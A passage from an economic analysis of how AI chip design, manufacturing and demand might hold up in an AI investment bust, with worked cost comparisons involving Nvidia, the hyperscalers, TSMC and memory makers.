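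Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips but earn most of their money from advertising, shopping, software and ordinary cloud services. They could therefore keep funding chip development in an AI bust, much as Samsung used profits from phones and televisions to support its memory business. Designing an advanced chip costs at least several hundred million dollars, which is very little for companies that each plan to spend more than $130 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

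In a bust, even a company that can afford to design its own chips may need too few of them to justify the expense. Suppose it spends $2 billion a year on design, and its chips cost 30 per cent less than Nvidia's. If it would otherwise buy $20 billion of Nvidia chips a year, it saves $6 billion. If it needs only $5 billion worth, it saves $1.5 billion, less than it spends on design. Nvidia would probably also cut its prices in a bust, which would reduce the saving further. Meta abandoned one of its own chips in 2022 after disappointing tests and bought Nvidia's instead.

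Nvidia spent about $18.5 billion on research in the year to January 2026. Even at a gross margin of 50 per cent, it could cover that with $37 billion of annual revenue, about a third of what it received in the quarter to October. Its research budget has presumably grown since, but a fall in sales alone would have to be very large to threaten it. Nvidia's $390 billion of purchase commitments are a greater danger. If a fifth of those purchases turned out to be worthless, the loss would be $78 billion, more than four years of research spending at the 2026 rate.

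Manufacturing technology has a broader customer base. TSMC's newest processes also make phone and computer processors, so Apple and others would help pay for them if orders for AI chips fell. HBM and advanced packaging depend much more on AI. The hyperscalers could support their development, as Intel, TSMC and Samsung supported ASML's, and memory buyers already pay large deposits. But ASML's customers expected to need its machines, and a hyperscaler with idle chips would have less reason to invest in better memory or packaging.

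A glut also makes new chips harder to sell. The new $40,000 chip in the earlier example costs $1.06 an hour, including 30 cents to run it, while switching on an idle chip costs only 30 cents an hour. The new chip would have to do the work of more than three and a half old ones to be worth buying. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49 per cent a year, an improvement that large would take a little over three years.

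Chip designers could shorten this wait by reducing running costs, since an owner who leaves a chip idle saves mostly on electricity. If the new chip cost 10 cents an hour to run, it would have to replace only about three old ones. If Nvidia also halved the price, the chip would have to replace only 1.6. In a bust, designers would therefore have more reason to work on cheaper, more efficient chips than on the fastest possible ones. JDS Uniphase made a similar shift when it turned from long-distance networks to equipment for cities and offices.
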